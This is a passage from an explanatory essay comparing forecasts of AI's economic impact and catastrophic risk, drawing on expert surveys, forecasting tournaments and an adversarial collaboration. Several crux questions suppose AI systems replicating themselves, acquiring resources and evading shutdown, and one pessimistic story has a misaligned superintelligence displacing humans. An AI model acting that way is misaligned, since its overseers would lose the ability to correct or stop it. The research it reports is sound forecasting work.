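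Draper could let data set much of the weight in the Challenger case, because his models made different predictions about flights that had already happened. No one has a record of past AI takeovers, but models may also disagree about earlier events. Suppose the 40% model gave a 60% chance of a serious loss-of-control incident by some date, and the 1% model gave a 20% chance. If the incident happens, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the 40% model from 10% to

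(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

and the overall risk rises to 10.75%. If both models had predicted the incident with the same confidence, it would have changed nothing. Many models of AI risk make no clear predictions about the next few years, so their weights come mostly from judgement.

Counting published models is a poor way to weight them. Bates's eleven models would count eleven times, although they were all the same chain. Related climate models can seem like independent evidence in the same way. Some weight should also go to models that nobody has written down, but a forecaster would have to guess the risk under them, and there is no good method for that.

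An average is most useful when someone must make a single decision and has reasons for the weights. If the weights are close to arbitrary, or the people involved can't agree on them, reporting the range from 1% to 40% is more honest than reporting 4.9%. Grossi likewise separates risk, which has usable probabilities, from uncertainty, which doesn't. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects governments' use of such estimates.

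A single extreme model can set the edge of a range, which is also a weakness of the IPCC's p-box. Reporting the average together with each model's answer and weight is often best. Readers who think the 40% model deserves a weight of 2% can then work out their own total of 1.8%.

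## Surveys that ask experts for conditional forecasts

Anyone who averages several models has to judge how likely each one is and what it predicts. Surveys can collect both judgements from many people by asking how likely various AI scenarios are and then asking for conditional forecasts, which assume that a given scenario happens. If two economists expect different rates of growth, their conditional forecasts can show whether they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy.

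Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran a survey of this kind about the American economy. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did not. Reweighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

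### Rapid progress in AI, modest changes in growth

Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving taxis anywhere people can drive | 47% |
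| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but laws, customs or practical difficulties could still delay its use. Respondents had to allow for such delays in their economic forecasts. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth, both unconditionally and assuming the rapid scenario.

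| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their overall growth forecast is barely above the recent average of 2.4%. Their most common explanation was that economies take decades to absorb a new technology, as happened with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median is close to explosive growth of 30% a year. Still, the economists' forecast for that scenario implies an economy about 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast does.

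In a summary of the study, Karger and colleagues report that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts gave different reasons. Some expected breakthroughs in science and technology to outweigh all of these obstacles. Others doubted that American GDP would still be very meaningful in such a changed world, since it might not include production in space.

The labour-force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% if AI progress was rapid. Even in the slow scenario, the median forecast was 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute about four points of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. Economists were also much less sure of their forecasts for the rapid scenario,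 in which the median economist gave a 10% chance that participation would be 45.5% or lower.

### Splitting the variance four ways

The law of total variance, used earlier to separate the spread within models from the spread between them, also applies to scenarios and forecasters. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts and split the total variance into four parts. The table shows the results for economists.

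| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

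Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement among forecasters about the effects of AI contributes far more than disagreement about the scenario. For growth in 2030, it contributes more than 50 times as much.

The two scenario rows have simple formulas. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to the rapid scenario, and let D be the difference between the group's average forecast in that scenario and its average in the other two combined. Then

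Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario = average of p(1 − p) × D²

Disagreement about the scenario = Var(p) × D²

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Disagreement about the scenario accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects for 3%. The method can therefore detect a disagreement that is mostly about AI. But it attributes 78% of the variance to the forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

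### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, rather than over how quickly businesses would adopt it or how well it could replace human work.

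The estimates Cunningham collected give this view some support. Many of the low ones assume AI with limited abilities. A Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 points leaves out robots and outdoor work, for example, and several others use Acemoglu's assumption that businesses will profitably automate only 23% of the tasks AI could affect. By contrast, Korinek and Suh assume in one scenario that AI can do all work within 20 years, and their model then gives growth of about 18% a year.

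A model's output can differ from its author's forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of *GATE*, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, although the model produces this result under some reasonable parameter values. He thought such growth would take longer, and he was unsure about the model itself. The range of published estimates may therefore exaggerate how much their authors disagree.

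Cunningham and Karger could both be right about the forecasters they studied. Disagreement about scenarios contributes Var(p) × D² to the variance, where D is the difference that economists expect rapid AI progress to make to growth. Karger and colleagues' results imply that D is about one percentage point for growth in 2030, so economists' disagreement about AI can't have much effect on their growth forecasts. With everything else unchanged, D would have to be about seven points for the two kinds of disagreement to contribute equally. A forecaster who expects 18% or 30% growth from advanced AI has a D much larger than seven points.

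The split is therefore good evidence of why these economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence of why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth. The second disagreement also appears to be economic, since the economists forecast only 3.5% growth by mid-century even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. However, "most tasks" doesn't specify how many tasks humans keep in the rapid scenario, so two forecasters who share a weak-link model could still forecast very different growth if they assumed different numbers.

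### Limits of the variance split

Each scenario combines several abilities, from writing novels to working in factories. Two people could choose the same scenario while imagining different AI systems, and the split would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. Karger and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because respondents whose written reasons departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

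The split also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall. This hides a large disagreement about how likely slow progress is. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for the rapid scenario. But separating slow from moderate progress would probably add only one or two percentage points to the share of variance from disagreement about scenarios, because the median growth forecasts for 2030 were close, at 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one.

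The exclusion of incoherent answers is harder to assess. Some people gave an overall range too narrow to be consistent with their range for the rapid scenario and the probability they assigned to it. The researchers dropped between 6% and 16% of economists' answers for this reason, depending on the question, and up to 42% of the public's. People were most likely to fail this test if they gave the rapid scenario a high probability and expected its effects to be large or very uncertain. Dropping their answers could make disagreement about AI look less important than it is.

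The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they measured the spread, which limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. They displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which may have drawn forecasts towards past rates.

A more basic problem with the 2050 forecasts is that the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in the following 20 years. Two economists who both assume slow progress to 2030 might expect very different AI systems by 2050, so some of the 39.7% in the table could reflect disagreement about AI's capabilities. Among the AI experts, the corresponding figure was 61.7%, well above their individual uncertainty. The result for growth in 2030 is better evidence against Cunningham's view because disagreement about AI's capabilities could affect it much less.

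### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a partial check. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers about once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the early waves, disagreement among experts contributed about as much to the spread of forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty did, a larger share than in most of Karger and colleagues' results. For example, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected a tenth or less.

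In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the original survey. The median overall growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys, and the forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.0% on the panel and 3.3% in the original. The panel considered rapid progress more likely but did not forecast higher growth, which supports Karger and colleagues' conclusion, although the two surveys recruited their experts differently.

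The panel's AI experts disagreed much more about the long-range effects. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for growth in 2045–49 was 6%, but a quarter of them expected less than 4% and another quarter more than 11%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey wave of April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

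The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the two medians imply an overall chance of AGI by 2050 of roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

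The same wave repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts now put the chance of level 8 at 35%, level 9 at 24% and level 10 at 11%. Most individuals changed their answer by less than a level in the nine months between the two surveys.

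### How wording changes the answer

The panel's first report, in 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers, including the blogger Titotal, objected because the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

The objection was correct, because forecasters with very different beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose one forecaster is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and the rest will choose the moderate one. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the first gives the rapid scenario almost no chance of winning the vote. The original wording also did not distinguish between a scenario that describes the future exactly and one that is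 only the closest of the three. The institute revised its report, which now describes the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. Karger and colleagues avoided the first problem by asking for the probability that a panel would judge each scenario the best match.

A change of wording can have an even larger effect. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues gave medians of 2047 for AI outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The gap arose because one question asked about every task and the other about every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to full automation also requiring economic deployment, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

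An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps people who think about whole occupations picture a particular surgeon or teacher and find more obstacles. The gap can't come from different economic models, because the forecasts did not cover adoption.

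Both medians also moved earlier within a year, by 13 years from about 2060 and by 48 years from about 2164. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as more reliable than the dates themselves. Both forecasts are now old, since the surveyed researchers gave them before most of the AI progress that later forecasters have tried to explain.

### Risks and benefits in slow and rapid scenarios

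The panel's next two waves asked about specific consequences of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median forecast was 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress.

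The experts agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill so many people. Carlsmith's fifth step involves much the same question.

The median expert attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk to AI in the slow-progress scenario and 67% in the rapid one. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it would become involved in almost every other danger, such as war or disease. One forecaster could therefore count a catastrophe with several causes as AI risk while another did not.

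The political forecasts also varied. By the index the survey used, two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian. Overall, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two until 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecast was a roughly 25% chance of at least two more authoritarian countries in the top ten. Experts who gave high figures expected AI to strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

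*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey wave on benefits, also found large differences between scenarios, though not on every question. The table combines its results with the forecasts on catastrophe and the forecasts from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues.

| Median forecast | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
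|---|---|---|
| American life satisfaction in 2050, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| American unemployment in 2050 | 5% | 6% |
| American labour-force participation in 2050 | 59% | 55% |
| Annual American growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour's share of American output in 2050 | 52% | 45% |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
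| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Expected life satisfaction hardly differs between the two scenarios, and forecasters pointed out that global life satisfaction had barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Expected unemployment is also similar in both scenarios, although labor force participation differs, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Forecasts of unemployment alone would therefore miss most of the expected effect on jobs.

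The forecasts for disease deaths and catastrophic risk differ most in relative terms. Not all the experts expected new drugs to be the main reason for fewer deaths. Some pointed out that poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing treatments, while others thought AI could reduce the poverty itself. Two people could forecast 500,000 deaths for these different reasons and would respond differently to news that AI had discovered a better malaria drug.

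### What scenarios can reveal about causal models

These differences between scenarios may have causes other than AI. Karger and colleagues point out that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too. For example, a war that cut off the supply of chips would slow AI and also damage the economy. If forecasters took such a war into account, part of the lower growth in their slow scenario would come from the war. A forecast conditional on rapid progress therefore differs from a forecast of what would happen if a government deliberately sped AI up.

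A question can have a similar median forecast in every scenario and still not be robust, because a scenario specifies how capable AI is, and forecasters still need a causal model to predict what that capability does. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2045–49 differ by only 1.5 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios, but within the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range runs from 1% to 7%. Economists probably disagree within scenarios partly because they use different causal models and partly because they assume different parameters, but the survey can't separate these causes. An individual economist's range may also reflect doubt about which model is right.

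Forecasters could learn more by choosing conditions that distinguish between mechanisms. They could ask experts to forecast growth if AI can do all office work but robots remain poor at physical work, and again if robots become good at it. Economists who believe in weak links should expect growth to differ greatly between the two cases. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions about decisions, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic policies.

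Karger and colleagues asked about six economic policies. Economists thought a federal job guarantee would raise participation more than any of the other policies, but only 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public. The two groups' forecasts for the economy differ far less than their support for the policy, so their disagreement must come largely from values or from other expected effects.

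None of these surveys asks whether humans, AI systems or competition will control the far future. Most of their questions cover the period up to 2050, and a few extend to 2100. The question about authoritarian governments comes closest, but it concerns which humans will rule. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* includes a forecast for the next thousand years, but it is about severe harm to humanity rather than control.

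A conditional survey about control could ask how likely a world government is, and then how likely an evolutionary future would be with and without one. Nobody could check the answers for centuries, but they could show whether people who disagree about the far future expect different political conditions or different outcomes under the same conditions.

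## Structured debates between forecasters who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two exercises in which forecasters had to answer each other's arguments, which survey respondents never have to do. The aim was to see whether discussion would bring the forecasters' estimates of AI risk closer together.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

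The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every threat, and the gap was widest for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy has not settled which group deserves more trust.

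Critics suspected that the debate had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant said that fewer people commented as the tournament went on.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

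The institute tested these objections in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, was published in 2025.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views.

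The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

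Each side could state most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed an important omission in the sceptics' account of the concerned position. It left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics argued that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. One concerned participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Carlsmith's reviewers had also split over which outcome requires many conditions.

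### How the researchers scored cruxes

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely it was to resolve "yes" and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. All but one of these questions would resolve by 2030.

A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. The researchers combined the two requirements in a score called value of information, which is the expected reduction in a forecaster's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a forecaster is certain and highest at 50%:

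H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If c is the chance of a "yes", and the probability of catastrophe is p now, p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no", then

Value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if she learned that they will and fall to 15.7% if she learned that they won't. Her entropy, using base-10 logarithms, is 0.217 now and would average about 0.213 once she knew the answer. The question would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, where knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove 100%. That 2% is comparable to the figures for the concerned group's best cruxes.

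Each group's highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds: superforecasters for the sceptics, and five well-known researchers on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals) for the concerned group. The median sceptic would not change their own risk estimate at all if those researchers halved theirs. Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

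A second score measured how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

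For the pair with the median score, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more. A "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's estimates of the chance of a "yes", which were 15% and 31.5%, into a single figure of 22%. The expected gap is then

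0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

This is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%.

In percentage points, even this reduction comes entirely from combining the two estimates. Using the concerned participant's own 31.5% chance of a "yes", that person's average estimate after the answer is still 22.9%, because consistent forecasts must average to the current estimate. The pair would also remain at least 19 points apart whatever METR found, so most of their disagreement is about what would happen once AI systems had these abilities, or about dangers unrelated to them.

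The one crux with a later date shows a difference in causal models even more clearly. Participants forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower forecast than every concerned participant. But views on what such growth would imply about existential risk did not split along group lines. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control powerful AI, while others reasoned that such growth would mean AI was powerful enough to be dangerous.

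### Longer periods and broader outcomes

The gap between the groups depends heavily on the wording of the question. The table gives median forecasts, using the final estimates for existential catastrophe.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
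| AI causes any of several severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| AI causes any of those harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |
| AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 1.0 | 2 |

The severe harms are extinction, a halving of the human population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups disagreed less when the questions covered broader harms and longer periods. Including broader harms greatly reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts but increases the gap in percentage points, while extending the period reduces both the ratio and the gap.

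Many sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places, so the definition of existential catastrophe excluded most of the disasters they considered plausible. They sometimes gave higher probabilities than the concerned group for less extreme harms. For example, the median sceptic gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% in the concerned group.

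The similar totals for the next thousand years hide opposite expectations about timing.

| When the first severe harm occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) The concerned group expects one dangerous transition, after which humanity is either ruined or fairly safe. The sceptics expect the danger to arrive later and last longer, though even their figures imply far more risk per century before 2200 than after it. The answer to the thousand-year question is therefore robust across these two views in a weak sense, since two different causal stories happen to give similar totals and a third could easily give a different one. The agreement would also disappear if both groups learned that humanity had reached 2200 unharmed,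 because the concerned group would then expect almost no further danger, while the sceptics would expect a good deal.

Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The groups differ this much even though they agree almost exactly about how likely AI is to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100.

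The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills might take much longer than cognitive ones. Society might also decide not to use the systems widely. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. The first two reasons resemble the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's growth model. A forecaster could apply the same view of weak links to both debates and so expect slow growth and a late transfer of power.

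However, the question does not distinguish between the three outcomes for control, because AI could be the main force even in a human-controlled or an evolutionary future. Some participants also said that AI displacing humans would not necessarily be bad.

### Causal stories in podcast interviews

The collaboration took months and involved only 22 people. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing conversations, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises supporting them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the results and produced a final version.

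The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value or a definition. They then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for contradictions between their premises. Some contradictions depend on others. For example, if two guests disagree about whether AI will improve gradually, they may also disagree about whether safety measures can keep up, and settling the first dispute would settle the second. Koçak and colleagues call the disputes that don't depend on others "roots".

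Speakers contradict each other most often about the things they mention most, so the table compares each type's share of root disagreements with its share of all premises. Definitions make up the rest.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: all premises | Existential risk: roots | Jobs: all premises | Jobs: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
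| Current facts | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Values | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

The guests talked about current facts more than anything else, but those facts were seldom the source of their disagreements. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the state of the technology. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure by a bad one.

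The two sides' causal stories about existential risk differ on whether AI's makers design its behaviour or it emerges in ways they cannot foresee. The most common pessimistic story is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals pursues a future with no place for humans. Optimists reply that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI, because people design it, will lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

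On jobs, optimists expect automation to move people into better work and create new jobs, as it has before. Some pessimists expect the gains to go to a few people, while others argue that this pattern will end because machines can now do mental work too. Pairs of optimists and pessimists directly contradicted each other in only 37% of cases on jobs, compared with 82% on existential risk. For instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree over whether the economy will adjust without government help and how much is owed to people harmed by a change that is good on average.

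The distinction between forecasts and causal claims is less firm than the table suggests. A guest who says that most jobs will disappear probably has a mechanism in mind, but if the guest never mentions it, the disagreement may be classified as a forecast. The large share of forecasts in the jobs debate could therefore include disagreements about causes. The data also come from one programme that favours scientific and technical guests, and many of the speakers never had a chance to clarify their views to one another. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is reassuring about the extraction, but sorting disagreements by type requires more judgement.

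Koçak and colleagues say that the 2023 collaboration reached the same conclusion, that the disagreement is about causes and forecasts rather than morality. The collaboration supports the claim about causes and forecasts much better than the claim about morality, because none of the four explanations it examined (poor engagement, short-range expectations, long-range expectations and general worldview) was a conflict of moral values. Better evidence about the role of morality comes from the podcast study's third topic, the effect of AI on human relationships, where values and definitions seemed to play a larger part, although the sample was too small to be sure. The method can therefore apparently detect disagreements about values where they exist.

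### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they hold different philosophical views of how technology changes, and that technical knowledge cannot settle the matter. "Transformationalists" think AI will inevitably (the strong version) or probably (the weak version) transform society, while sceptics doubt this for many different reasons. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period it makes sense to predict technology, and what path technological progress follows.

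The inventor Ray Kurzweil is their main example of the strong view. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but argues that new technologies build on old ones, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues' model of AI capabilities has a similar shape but leaves open whether breakthroughs will continue, whereas Kurzweil considers their continuation a law. Fisher and Severini trace such reasoning to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

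Part of this explanation fits the other evidence well. The podcast guests' argument about jobs is largely about whether past automation is a guide to the future. In the 2023 collaboration, the two sides relied on different historical precedents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, and suggested this was a difference in worldview. A reader of the institute's summary gave a simpler reason, which is that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record.

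But views of history cannot explain most of the gap on existential risk. Both groups thought AI had about a 90% chance of surpassing people at most cognitive work this century. When they assumed that world output had grown by more than 15% in a single year, a sharp break with history, the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk was 26%, about fifty times the sceptics' 0.5%. They must disagree about what powerful AI systems would do, or about how people would respond.

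Fisher and Severini set aside whether transformative AI would be good or bad, so their explanation and the causal one mostly apply to different questions. Theirs is strongest on whether AI will transform society at all. Even there, calling the dispute "subjective" goes too far, because Jones and Tonetti turned a belief in historical continuity into a model with numbers that others can check, and anyone will be able to see whether growth exceeds 15% before 2070.

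They also point out that believing transformation is inevitable can help bring it about. A company or government that is sure someone will build AGI has a reason to try to build it first. The forecast then becomes part of the causal mechanism, and this effect is hard to capture in a debate or a set of podcast transcripts.

### Small groups and unstable answers

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the participants in the concerned group. The medians therefore do not represent the views of AI experts or superforecasters in general. With 11 people in each group, most cruxes were statistically indistinguishable in quality, though a few of the highest-ranked stood out.

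The conditional forecasts could change a great deal with more thought. Participants twice estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI were to kill people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second event. The median among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, which was below the group's original estimate. The events had first looked like a serious warning but now seemed mildly reassuring, perhaps because society would have time to react. However, individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

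People may also react to events differently than they predict. The concerned participants mostly expected government policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several became less worried during the project because governments were paying attention.

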